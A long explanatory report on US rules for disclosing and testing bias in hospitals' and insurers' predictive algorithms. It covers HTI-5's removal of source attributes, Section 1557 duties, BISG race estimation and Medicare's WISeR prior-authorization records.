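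In its proposal, the office had given several practical reasons for the removal. Vendors said that clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the entries, and that the burden discouraged innovation. The benefits the office had predicted for HTI-1 had not appeared, and technology companies outside the certification programme did not face the same requirements. In the final rule, the office added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to the Nonalgorithmic essay, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal.

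### Whether anyone opened the entries

The office said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. That covers only public evidence, and hospitals have little reason to announce that a committee has read a document. Vendors are better placed to know, since they could build their software to count how often users open an entry.

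In the same proposal, the office cited test reports from three large vendors to show that clinicians used a feature for reconciling patients' medication lists. One report counted 66 million medications reconciled by Epic's customers. The office cited no such count for source attributes. The remark about clinicians' lack of time came from an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, the records vendors' trade group. The entries had then been available for less than four months, and the association's members were paying to produce them.

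The letter concerned clinicians during care, but the office used it to support a broader conclusion, that it had been wrong to think the information would be valuable to health care organisations deciding whether to adopt a tool. A nurse's lack of time to read about training data on a night shift is not evidence of how useful that information is to a purchasing committee with weeks to decide. Some commenters made this point, saying that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The text of HTI-1 supports them to some extent, because it required vendors to give access to "a limited set of identified users" rather than everyone who saw an alert.

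Committees that consult the entries only to choose a model would produce little traffic. If one committee at each of the 95 organisations running the second version of Epic's sepsis model had opened the model's entries once in 2025, the vendor would have recorded 95 visits. A single hospital with 200 patients, scoring each patient every 15 minutes, would have generated 19,200 sepsis scores a day. The entries would have looked almost unused even if every organisation had relied on them to choose the model.

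However, the critics have no evidence that those 95 visits took place. One documented case would have disproved the office's claim, and hospitals had two months of public comment in which to describe one. The California Department of Justice's letter, a point-by-point reply to the office, does not name a hospital that opened a source attribute or changed a decision because of one.

The evidence mostly concerns whether people want disclosure, rather than whether they use it. Providers told the department that they valued understandable information from vendors. In a March 2025 survey of more than 150 members of the Coalition for Health AI, about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. But the respondents included technology companies and academics, and all belonged to an organisation that promotes model cards. People also tend to say that transparency is important whether or not they read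 the documents. Thirty-six health systems introduced the coalition's card, which is closer to evidence of use, but the letter does not describe what they did with it.

Use was probably low in 2025, especially among clinicians, but nobody has published figures on use by the people best placed to benefit from the information. Before deciding, the office could have required vendors to report how often users opened the entries, or surveyed a sample of hospital committees.

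### Whether the entries did any good

When the office adopted HTI-1, it predicted that disclosure would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models. For sepsis alone, it estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals switching to models that catch more cases. In the 2025 proposal, it said it had no public evidence that disclosure had led hospitals to drop deficient or untested algorithms, or to test a tool on their own patients.

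Eleven months is too short to expect such evidence. The national study of the kidney waiting-time correction appeared in 2026, three years after the policy began, even though researchers could simply count transplants. A disclosure rule works through thousands of purchasing decisions that hospitals don't publish, so its effect would take longer to appear and be harder to isolate.

Seven months after the entries became available, more than 100 organisations were still running the older, weaker version of Epic's sepsis model. If disclosure worked as the office had predicted, one might expect more of them to have switched by then. The delay may have other causes, such as the staff time needed to tune and test a new version, but disclosure alone was clearly not enough to make these organisations replace the model.

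The content of the entries may also be to blame. A vendor only had to report one fairness result, using a measure and data it chose, and could leave out what the model had learned to predict. Even if every committee had read such entries closely, many would have learned little about bias. The California Department of Justice argues that if providers find the cards hard to use, the office should revise them instead of abandoning them. Given these weaknesses, that is reasonable, but it supports a different list from the one in HTI-1.

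There is also little direct evidence that better documents improve purchasing. Researchers could gather some by running the self-test suggested earlier across many committees and comparing which tools they bought. If committees with full results by group chose the same tools as those with a typical vendor's summary, the office's case would be much stronger.

### Cost and competition

The vendors' complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. A company that supplied a sepsis model as part of its records system had to document it, but a company that sold a rival model separately did not. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable", and the office conceded that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar products alike.

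The California Department of Justice replied that the office should not lower its standard to match the least regulated companies. Because most hospitals get predictive models from their records vendor, a rule limited to those vendors still covered much of the market. Removing the rule treats the companies equally but leaves hospitals with less information to compare.

The cost of source attributes is harder to judge. The office projects that HTI-5 as a whole will save $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion at present value. Those figures cover changes to 21 criteria, many of which have nothing to do with AI, so they can't be weighed against the value of source attributes alone. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the rule, explains that a vendor must build each certified feature to a federal specification, have an accredited body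 test it, document it and keep it current through every software release. For source attributes, that meant a screen for each predictive tool.

After the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the changes without mentioning source attributes. It said it expected these changes to benefit providers as well as software developers.

### What hospitals will have to ask for

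Under HTI-5, vendors can still publish the same information, and some may. But a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it will need to require it by contract. The fallbacks the office named do not replace the disclosure requirement. Many decision-support tools inside records systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and the nondiscrimination rule places its duties on hospitals and insurers, not vendors. A hospital may therefore still have to find out whether a tool uses race or sex as an input after certification no longer requires the vendor to disclose it.

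The requirement remains in force until 28 December, so hospitals with certified software can still open the entries for the tools they run and save a copy. The copy records what the vendor stated about a tool's data, testing and monitoring while the hospital was using it, and the hospital can compare those statements with the tool's later results. Unless a contract requires it, the vendor may not provide comparable information for the next version.

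The Nonalgorithmic essay recommends making all 31 attributes a term of the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. That would preserve what HTI-1 provided, along with its omissions. An administrator concerned about bias should add the outcome the model was trained to predict and the threshold used for each reported result. The contract should also name the fairness measures, so that the vendor cannot pick the one that makes its product look best, and require the number of cases in each group. If the vendor has no external results, it should say who has tested the tool and where.

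Large health systems can probably get such terms, but smaller hospitals have less leverage. In a different part of HTI-5, the office accepted that this matters. It had proposed removing all 13 of the programme's privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to get those features written into a contract.

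Gayed defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers cannot easily check security themselves, while the way a vendor explains its AI can be left to the market. That distinction is hard to sustain for the attributes that concern bias. A hospital can measure a tool's sensitivity on its own patients, but only the vendor knows whose data the model was trained on and whether it failed a test elsewhere. Small hospitals could improve their position by asking for this information jointly through a purchasing group, or by requiring the Coalition for Health AI's card, a standard form that a vendor may already have completed for a larger customer.

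## What must hospitals do about a bias, and what do they do?

From 28 December, vendors of certified records software will no longer have to tell US hospitals how they checked predictive tools for fairness. Hospitals will still have a legal duty not to discriminate when they use these tools, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care.

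### What the federal rule requires

The US Department of Health and Human Services regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) explicitly applies the ban on discrimination to decision-support tools. It binds hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money. It counts payments under Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, as federal money, so it also binds many doctors' practices. It binds a software company only if the company itself receives such funding or falls under the law in some other way.

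Under 45 CFR 92.210, a covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of decision-support tools. It must also make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The ban on discrimination took effect in July 2024, and the other two duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

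The regulation covers anything that supports a clinical decision, with or without a computer, including kidney equations and software that insurers use to judge whether care is medically necessary. HHS also cites a paper flowchart for rationing intensive care in an emergency, which might screen out disabled patients without anyone assessing them individually. During the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigated rationing plans like this, and six states revised theirs.

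The standard for a reasonable search varies by hospital. The Office for Civil Rights may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customised it, what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small clinic. It also lists medical journals, professional associations and news reports as places a hospital may learn of a problem, so a hospital would struggle to claim it did not know about a well-publicised fault.

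HHS declined to prescribe a specific remedy. A hospital that still uses the race-adjusted kidney equation could, for example, switch to the race-free one. The effort required depends on the input. HHS calls race "highly suspect" but accepts that age often has a sound clinical purpose, so showing that age belongs in the model may be enough.

Some commenters wanted developers to share the liability, and one wanted protection for hospitals that use a tool as its developer intended. HHS replied that each covered organisation must comply regardless of the developer's liability. Hospitals do not have to obtain a developer's training data, but a hospital that has reason to believe a tool uses race, or that ought to know it could discriminate, should consult public sources or ask the developer. HHS expected the certification disclosures to help with this, and said the two rules would work together.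 Without those disclosures, a hospital still has a duty to ask, but a developer not covered by Section 1557 has no duty under it to answer.

### What a search for inputs misses

The duty to search covers inputs that measure a protected characteristic directly. HHS decided there were too many proxies, or indirect measures, for hospitals to find them all. It advises caution with tools known to use proxies, and says the general ban still covers discrimination by proxy. A hospital can therefore break the law by using a tool it had no specific duty to look for.

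The tools from earlier sections show how loosely the search is connected to harm:

| Tool | Must the hospital search for it because of race? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney equation with a race adjustment | Yes | Delayed Black patients' access to the transplant list |
| Colorectal cancer model that includes race | Yes | Improved predictions and put more Black patients in the high-risk group |
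| Care-management score trained on cost | No | Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify |
| Appointment no-show model used for double-booking | Probably not, because scheduling mostly falls outside the rule | Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often |

A search might still find the care-management score if it used age or sex, as most clinical models do. The duty to reduce risk, read literally, would then cover any discrimination that results from the tool, whichever input led the hospital to it. But a hospital that checks one variable at a time would probably record that age is clinically justified and move on. It would then miss the racial gap, which only a comparison of equally sick patients of different races would reveal.

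A vendor can also get a model off the hospital's list of tools with racial inputs by deleting race from it, even if the deletion makes predictions worse for Black patients. Administrators should keep the list because the law requires it, but they should choose which tools to audit by looking at what happens to the patients the tools flag.

The regulation does not apply to billing, scheduling or staffing software that is unrelated to clinical decisions about patients. This exclusion matters more each year because these uses are growing fastest. Among hospitals with predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using them for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%, according to Chang and colleagues. HHS knew of research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients, and asked the public whether it should extend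 the provision to these tools.

### What the courts and the government have changed

On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision-support tools. The notice confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. HHS said at the same time that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the protections for sex that the ruling did not affect.

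A later change may affect biased software more. HHS's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, used to prohibit disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In law, a practice has a disparate impact if it treats everyone alike on paper but disadvantages one group in its results. The care-management score closely fits this definition, since nobody is known to have intended its effect on Black patients.

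In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations that December (Federal Register, 2025), and HHS announced the same change on 23 July 2026, effective immediately. HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and pushed hospitals towards race-based decisions to avoid trouble. It will still consider statistical disparities when judging whether someone discriminated on purpose.

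It is unclear how far this change affects Section 1557. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), an article by an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 was itself built on the disparate-impact model. But Section 1557 borrows its enforcement mechanisms from older laws, including Title VI, and the same office enforces both. The written duties on decision-support tools have not changed, though a hospital now seems unlikely to face federal action over race merely because a tool produces unequal results.

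Patients can do little about this themselves. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, and LeadingAge concludes that this effectively leaves people with such claims without recourse under that law. When the Justice Department acted, the National Health Law Program (NHeLP), a legal advocacy group, warned that discriminatory effects in health care would be harder to identify and remedy. Complaints were already unlikely because few patients know that a tool scored them. Commenters had asked HHS to require hospitals to tell patients, but it declined, citing cost. Patients can still request their records, which may mention a tool.

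The July change also affects how a hospital should repair a tool. One of the provisions HHS deleted had let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. A hospital that set a lower threshold for Black patients might now face a complaint of intentional discrimination. Changing the label from cost to illness would carry less of that risk, because the same score and threshold would apply to everyone. Administrators should take legal advice before adopting any repair that treats patients differently by race.

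Enforcement was hard to predict even before this. In spring 2025, shortly before the new duties began, the American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several compliance resources from its website and was going through a large reorganisation, which left its intentions unclear. Hospitals may wait a long time for federal investigators to define "reasonable efforts".

### How the European Union divides the work

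The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more of developers. Most AI that is part of a medical device requiring approval by an outside body counts as high-risk. So do certain uses, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health care services.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that state its accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. A vendor could use "when appropriate" to omit the group results, which a purchaser most wants, but a hospital still has a legal basis for asking for them. Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and ensure that any input data under the hospital's control are relevant and sufficiently representative. The duty on input data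 would apply to a fault like the one in which two hospitals extracted emergency visits differently.

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harm those groups could suffer and what the organisation will do if it occurs. These points are closer to what an administrator should ask about than whether the system uses race as an input. The requirement covers the uses the law lists as high-risk, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public hospital would have to assess an emergency triage tool, but perhaps not a sepsis alarm approved as a device.

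The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A European hospital should confirm which timetable is in force before it relies on these articles in a negotiation.

### What hospitals say they do

The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* summarises a study, led by Paige Nong, of 2,425 US hospitals that answered a national survey in 2023. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

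Federal analysts who used the same survey reported a higher figure, 73%. They counted 44% of hospitals as having checked all or most of their models for bias and another 29% as having checked some or a few. Both figures can be right, and the gap between them is a reason to ask how many models were checked whenever a hospital reports that it checks for bias.

| Share of hospitals with predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
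|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked at least some for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked at least some for bias | 73% | 74% |

The proportion of hospitals that checked at least some models for bias hardly changed, and about a quarter still checked none or had a respondent who didn't know. Most of the improvement probably came from hospitals that already checked some of their models and began to check more. In 2024, 79% of hospitals evaluated or monitored at least some models after putting them into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of them.

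Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and about half of those invited in 2024 responded. The figures do not show which groups of patients a hospital compared, on what measure, or what it did when it found a gap. A hospital that only compared average scores for men and women could truthfully report that it had checked for bias.

When asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, 66% of hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one group, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. The comparison only holds if each group has a different job, and the survey does not show how hospitals divide the work. If each group assumes another has compared the results for Black and white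 patients, having four groups is no better than having one.

### Which hospitals cannot check

Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely both to use predictive models and to evaluate them. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a larger system used such models, compared with 37% of independent ones. Larger, urban and system-owned hospitals were also more likely to test models for accuracy and bias on their own data. Nong points out that well-funded hospitals can design models around their own patients, while others buy them off the shelf and may get models that don't suit theirs.

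Even with more money, the smallest hospitals would have too few cases to check a tool fully for bias. Suppose a rural hospital has 1,000 stays a year and sepsis is as common there as in the Boston network, at about 3% of stays. It will see some 33 cases a year. If one patient in ten belongs to the group the hospital is worried about, that leaves three cases, too few to estimate the tool's sensitivity for that group. HHS takes a hospital's size into account when it judges what is reasonable, which is fair to the hospital but leaves its patients with less protection.

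Small rural hospitals need pooled results, either from the vendor or from a group of rural hospitals that run the same version of the tool. Their administrators would do better to spend their limited time getting those figures than attempting an audit that cannot succeed.

The California Department of Justice found, in the inquiry described earlier, that many hospitals leave vendors to check these tools, which California hospitals use for decisions ranging from treatment to revenue management. The department gave no count of hospitals, so its findings can't be compared with the survey percentages. They do suggest that some of the reported checks consist of reading what the vendor wrote. Under the federal rule, a hospital should consider a developer's product information, but it remains responsible even if the vendor has given assurances.

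### One review, from question to decision

Liu and colleagues published every step of the review of the postpartum depression model described earlier, including the fixes that the team rejected, which is unusual. The model was a weighted sum of 32 inputs, two of which described the patient's race. It was developed at an urban academic medical centre from records of births between 2015 and 2018. The health system planned to show clinicians a flag and the main predictors behind it.

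A governance group reviewed every model before it entered the records system. Its members came from the medical centre, a second centre in the same system, and the informatics, regulatory and legal fields. They asked whether experts had reviewed the model, whether anyone had validated it elsewhere and whether it contained sensitive variables. They questioned this model's use of race, noting that no direct causal link had been shown between race and postpartum depression, although care for the condition differs by race. They also doubted that a clinician who saw race listed as a leading predictor would know how to interpret it or what to do about it.

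The researchers then tested the model on 8,007 births from 2019, 788 of them with recorded depression, and on two other sets of records. At a threshold of 0.3, the original model flagged non-white patients 40% as often as white patients. Recorded depression was also less common among non-white patients, at 48% of the white rate. The model's sensitivity for the two groups differed by less than six percentage points.

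They compared five repairs. One set the race inputs to zero and left the other weights unchanged. Another removed race and retrained the model. The other three retrained it after giving more weight to combinations that were rarer than expected, such as non-white patients with a depression diagnosis. The patient numbers below are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates for 2019.

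| Version | Cases missed, out of 788 | False alarms | Non-white flag rate as a share of the white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 811 | 40% |
| Race set to zero | 32 | 644 | 62% |
| Race removed, model retrained | 47 | 317 | 49% |
| Reweighted, observed depression rates | 268 | 173 | 49% |
| Reweighted, published depression rates | 229 | 228 | 50% |
| Reweighted, race removed | 221 | 243 | 47% |

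The team considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, so it ruled out reweighting, which would have missed about 200 more mothers than the original model. Setting race to zero brought the flag rates closest together, but it made flags for non-white patients less reliable than flags for white patients by more than the 10 points the team would tolerate. The health system chose to remove race and retrain the model, which kept nearly all the sensitivity, cut false alarms by more than half, and met the reviewers' objection to showing race on the screen.

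The choice seems sensible on these figures, but it left the main disparity in place. The new model flagged non-white patients half as often as white patients, almost exactly the ratio in the recorded diagnoses. If clinicians at the centre had been missing depression in non-white mothers, the model had learned to miss it too. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. In their third set of records, from a wider research network with a more even racial mix, depression was equally common in non-white and white patients. That gives some reason for concern, but the two populations may differ, and neither set of records can show whether clinicians missed cases. An independent measure could, such as giving every mother in a sample the same depression questionnaire, whatever her doctor suspected.

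A clinician who saw race among the predictors might have wondered why it was there. Now that race has been removed, nothing on the screen shows that the tool flags some mothers half as often as others.

The review led the governance group to put less weight on whether a model contains sensitive variables and more on whether its performance, flag rates and error rates differ between groups. The federal rule still uses the presence of those variables to tell hospitals which tools to find. A hospital can check both the variables and the results, but it should expect to learn more from comparing results between groups.

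Few hospitals could repeat this exercise. The researchers built the model themselves, so they could retrain it four times, and they describe their health system as having ample resources. The published work also ends before clinicians used the tool. Gadhoumi and colleagues describe the next steps in a process at Duke Health, an academic system in North Carolina. After a model is developed on past records, it runs silently on current patients, so staff see no alerts. A small group of users then tests it against existing practice before it goes into general use with regular monitoring. A hospital that buys a finished product can skip the development stage but not the silent one, which is its best chance to find a biased threshold before the tool affects anyone.

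### Guidance, and what only a contract can secure

Hospitals without such a process can use the national guidance on the responsible use of AI that the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. It covers seven areas: governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. On bias, it advises hospitals to ask vendors about known risks and limitations, find out whether anyone has tested a tool on patients like theirs, and keep checking after deployment.

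The guidance was voluntary when it appeared, and it tells hospitals what to seek without requiring vendors to provide it. It is most useful for dividing the work, because a hospital can assign each area to a named person instead of sharing responsibility for bias among four bodies, none of which has the figures. Reporting safety events could also help with rare groups, because a single missed case means little until several hospitals describe similar ones.

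Everything that depends on the vendor's cooperation has to go into the purchase agreement. The previous section dealt with the information to request before buying. Several further rights matter once the tool is running, and no US rule described here gives them to a hospital:

- A deadline for the vendor to answer whether a tool uses race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, directly or through a known proxy. HHS expects the hospital to ask, so the hospital needs a vendor that must reply.
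- Access to a test copy, so that staff can submit altered cases. Without it, a hospital can compare outcomes between groups but can't run a counterfactual test or a Shapley breakdown.
- Storage of every score with its inputs, the threshold and the model version, for long enough to identify and compensate patients if a fault comes to light years later. The kidney correction failed for many people because nobody could find the old results.
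- Notice before the vendor changes the model, with new results for each group and time to run the new version silently.
- Permission to share audit results with other customers and with regulators. Small hospitals cannot pool their cases if each has promised to keep its findings secret.
- The right to switch the tool off for a group it serves badly, without paying a penalty or losing the rest of the records system.

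Vendors will resist some of these, and a test copy may expose how a proprietary model works. A hospital with little bargaining power could instead have the vendor run the tests on cases the hospital supplies and return every output. It should give priority to the stored scores and the notice of changes, because it can commission an audit later but cannot recreate records that nobody kept.

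## How is bias in insurers' algorithms tested and disclosed?

The federal rule that requires hospitals to look for discrimination in their tools also applies to many insurers. Insurers use their own algorithms for prior authorization (deciding whether to cover a treatment before it happens), for predicting how long a patient will need nursing care, and for choosing members for care programmes. They also make payments based on scores and diagnoses from hospitals' tools, so they have to judge evidence that others produced.

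The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), an organization of state insurance regulators, surveyed health insurers in 16 states. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, 92% of the insurers used AI or planned to use or explore it, and 83% were working with outside companies on it. The website Shadow AI Watch reports that in an NAIC survey, nearly a third of health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias.

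### Estimating race from a name and an address

Insurers that want to test for racial bias often have no record of their members' race. The usual workaround is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates race from two things every insurer knows:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given race. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in the member's area. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so an analyst multiplies the two terms for each race and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

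Suppose that 30% of people with a member's surname are Black and 70% are white, and that the member's area is home to 0.2% of the country's Black people and 0.05% of its white people. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006 for Black and 0.7 × 0.0005 = 0.00035 for white. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00095, gives a 63% probability that the member is Black, up from 30% based on the surname alone, and a 37% probability that the member is white.

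Some names indicate race or ethnicity much more clearly. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz in one Californian postcode has an 81% probability of being Hispanic, 13% of being white and 4% of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue. BISG puts Vietnamese, Chinese and Indian people in one category, but the name Nguyen is much more common where Vietnamese families have settled than in a mainly Chinese or Indian neighbourhood. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) deals with this problem by using voter files to find out which surnames are common in which places. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that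 the census, which supplies the formula's data, often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer names.

### How the estimate distorts a gap

An estimate that is wrong for one member in three can still be useful across thousands of members, but its errors make the gap that an audit finds larger or smaller than the true gap.

Suppose an insurer labels each member with the more probable race. Of 1,000 members it labels Black, 630 are Black and 370 are white. Of 1,000 it labels white, 900 are white and 100 are Black. The table shows the denial rates an auditor would find in two situations.

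| What drives denials | Denied, labelled Black | Denied, labelled white | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: the insurer denies 20% of requests from Black members and 10% from white members | 16.3% | 11.0% | 5.3 points | 10 points |
| Place: the insurer denies 15% of requests where the members labelled Black live and 10% elsewhere, whatever their race | 15.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

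In the first situation, mislabelling mixes members of the two groups and hides nearly half of the gap. In the second, the label picks up the effect of the address and exaggerates the gap between races, perhaps because clinics in some areas are short of staff and send incomplete paperwork. The auditor sees a gap of about five points in both situations.

McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found that BISG's errors are often correlated with the outcome under study and generally make disparities look smaller. Their correction compares people who live in the same place but whose surnames suggest different races. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, place and other known characteristics are taken into account. On North Carolina's voter file, which records voters' race and party, the correction cut the error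 in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

Insurance denials may differ from party registration, and the assumption would fail if a reviewer reacted to the name on a request. An insurer that reports "no significant racial gap" should state how it estimated race and whether it corrected for errors in those estimates. If it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) without a correction, a small gap offers little reassurance.

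### What state regulators ask for

The NAIC has written a model bulletin on AI for states to adopt, and Shadow AI Watch counted 25 that had done so by early April 2026. The bulletin recommends, but doesn't require, that insurers test for bias. The NAIC is firmer that existing insurance law applies whether a human, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision, so an insurer can't blame its vendor for an unlawful denial. The law firm Crowell explains this position in *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*.

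Regulators in 12 states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began a pilot of an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 2026. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, by the law firm Foley, describes its four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind its models. None of the four parts' titles mentions results for different groups of members, though an examiner could ask for them under high-risk systems. Trade groups criticised the tool heavily before the pilot began, according to *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025). Under the August timetable in Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*, company surveys were due to run until 30 September and a new version of the tool was due out for comment that month, so its wording was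 still changing in the autumn.

A 2021 Colorado statute prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through external consumer data, or through algorithms and models that use it. The state's first detailed rules, in 2023, covered life insurers. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended them to car insurers and health benefit plans from 15 October 2025. Insurers must document the principles that guide how they design, use and monitor these models. Health insurers had to submit a progress report to the state by 1 December 2025 and a compliance report by 1 July 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025).

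The rules apply only to models that use external consumer data, and an insurer that uses none can file a statement saying so. A score built entirely on the insurer's own claims, like the cost-based care-management score, may therefore not be covered. Colorado also did not tell health insurers at first how to measure discrimination. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) advised them to watch for guidance on quantitative testing that had not yet been published. An insurer could have excellent governance documents without ever having calculated its denial rates by race. The regulation also has a section on confidentiality, so members will probably never see what their insurer filed.

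Other state laws deal with who makes the decision. By April 2026, Washington, Texas and Arizona had laws in force that bar AI alone from denying a request as medically unnecessary, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. California's law, which took effect in 2025, also requires insurers to apply such tools fairly and without discrimination. Fairness is harder to verify than a human signature unless someone compares the results between groups.

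### Medicare Advantage and the lawsuits

Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, are regulated mainly by the federal government. Since 2024, CMS has required them to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. In guidance that year, CMS said a plan could consult a prediction of how long someone would need care but could not end coverage on the prediction alone. CMS also told plans in 2024 to publish a yearly comparison of their prior authorization results for members with and without a disability or a low income. The comparison did not include race, and in late 2025 CMS proposed dropping the requirement.

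Individual review matters for bias because a length-of-stay model learns from how long earlier patients stayed. If some went home early because they couldn't afford their share of the bill, the model learns to predict short stays for similar patients, regardless of how much care they need. Models trained to predict cost have the same kind of fault. A reviewer who only compares predictions with past stays won't find it.

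A separate federal rule gives many insurers 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven days to answer others. Since March 2026 it has also required them to publish figures on their decisions, but these are totals for a whole plan, which can hide gaps between groups of patients.

Patients have also filed several class actions alleging that Medicare Advantage insurers used AI to delay or deny care inappropriately, according to Mondaq's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs*. One, filed against UnitedHealth in 2023, concerns a tool that predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital. The complaints are about wrongful denials in general, so the plaintiffs could win without anyone comparing groups of patients. However, a lawsuit can force an insurer to hand over records it would not otherwise publish.

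Congress has obtained some of those records. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS disproportionately denied requests for care after a hospital stay, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR). CVS had started an AI programme in 2021 to cover less of this care. "Disproportionately" here refers to the type of care, so the finding does not show whether Black or poorer patients fared worse than others.

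### What the WISeR records show

The most detailed public record of an algorithm used in coverage decisions comes from Medicare, because public records law applies to it. In January 2026, CMS started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It brought prior authorization to 13 services in traditional Medicare that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies review the requests. Their software can approve a request by itself, but a human clinician must review every denial. Doctors may skip the request, but a reviewer then examines the claim before Medicare pays.

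The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for the contracts and for any tests of accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It sued in March when CMS did not answer. CMS released about 1,000 pages, which EFF published in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 more pages on 27 October.

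The first batch included a request that had waited 83 days for an answer due in three days. Two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, had denied more requests than it approved. The second batch contained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, a Newsweek article (Hanson, 2026), describes the letters.

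| Company and state | What CMS objected to | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said they had not affected clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |
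| Innovaccer, Ohio | An online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

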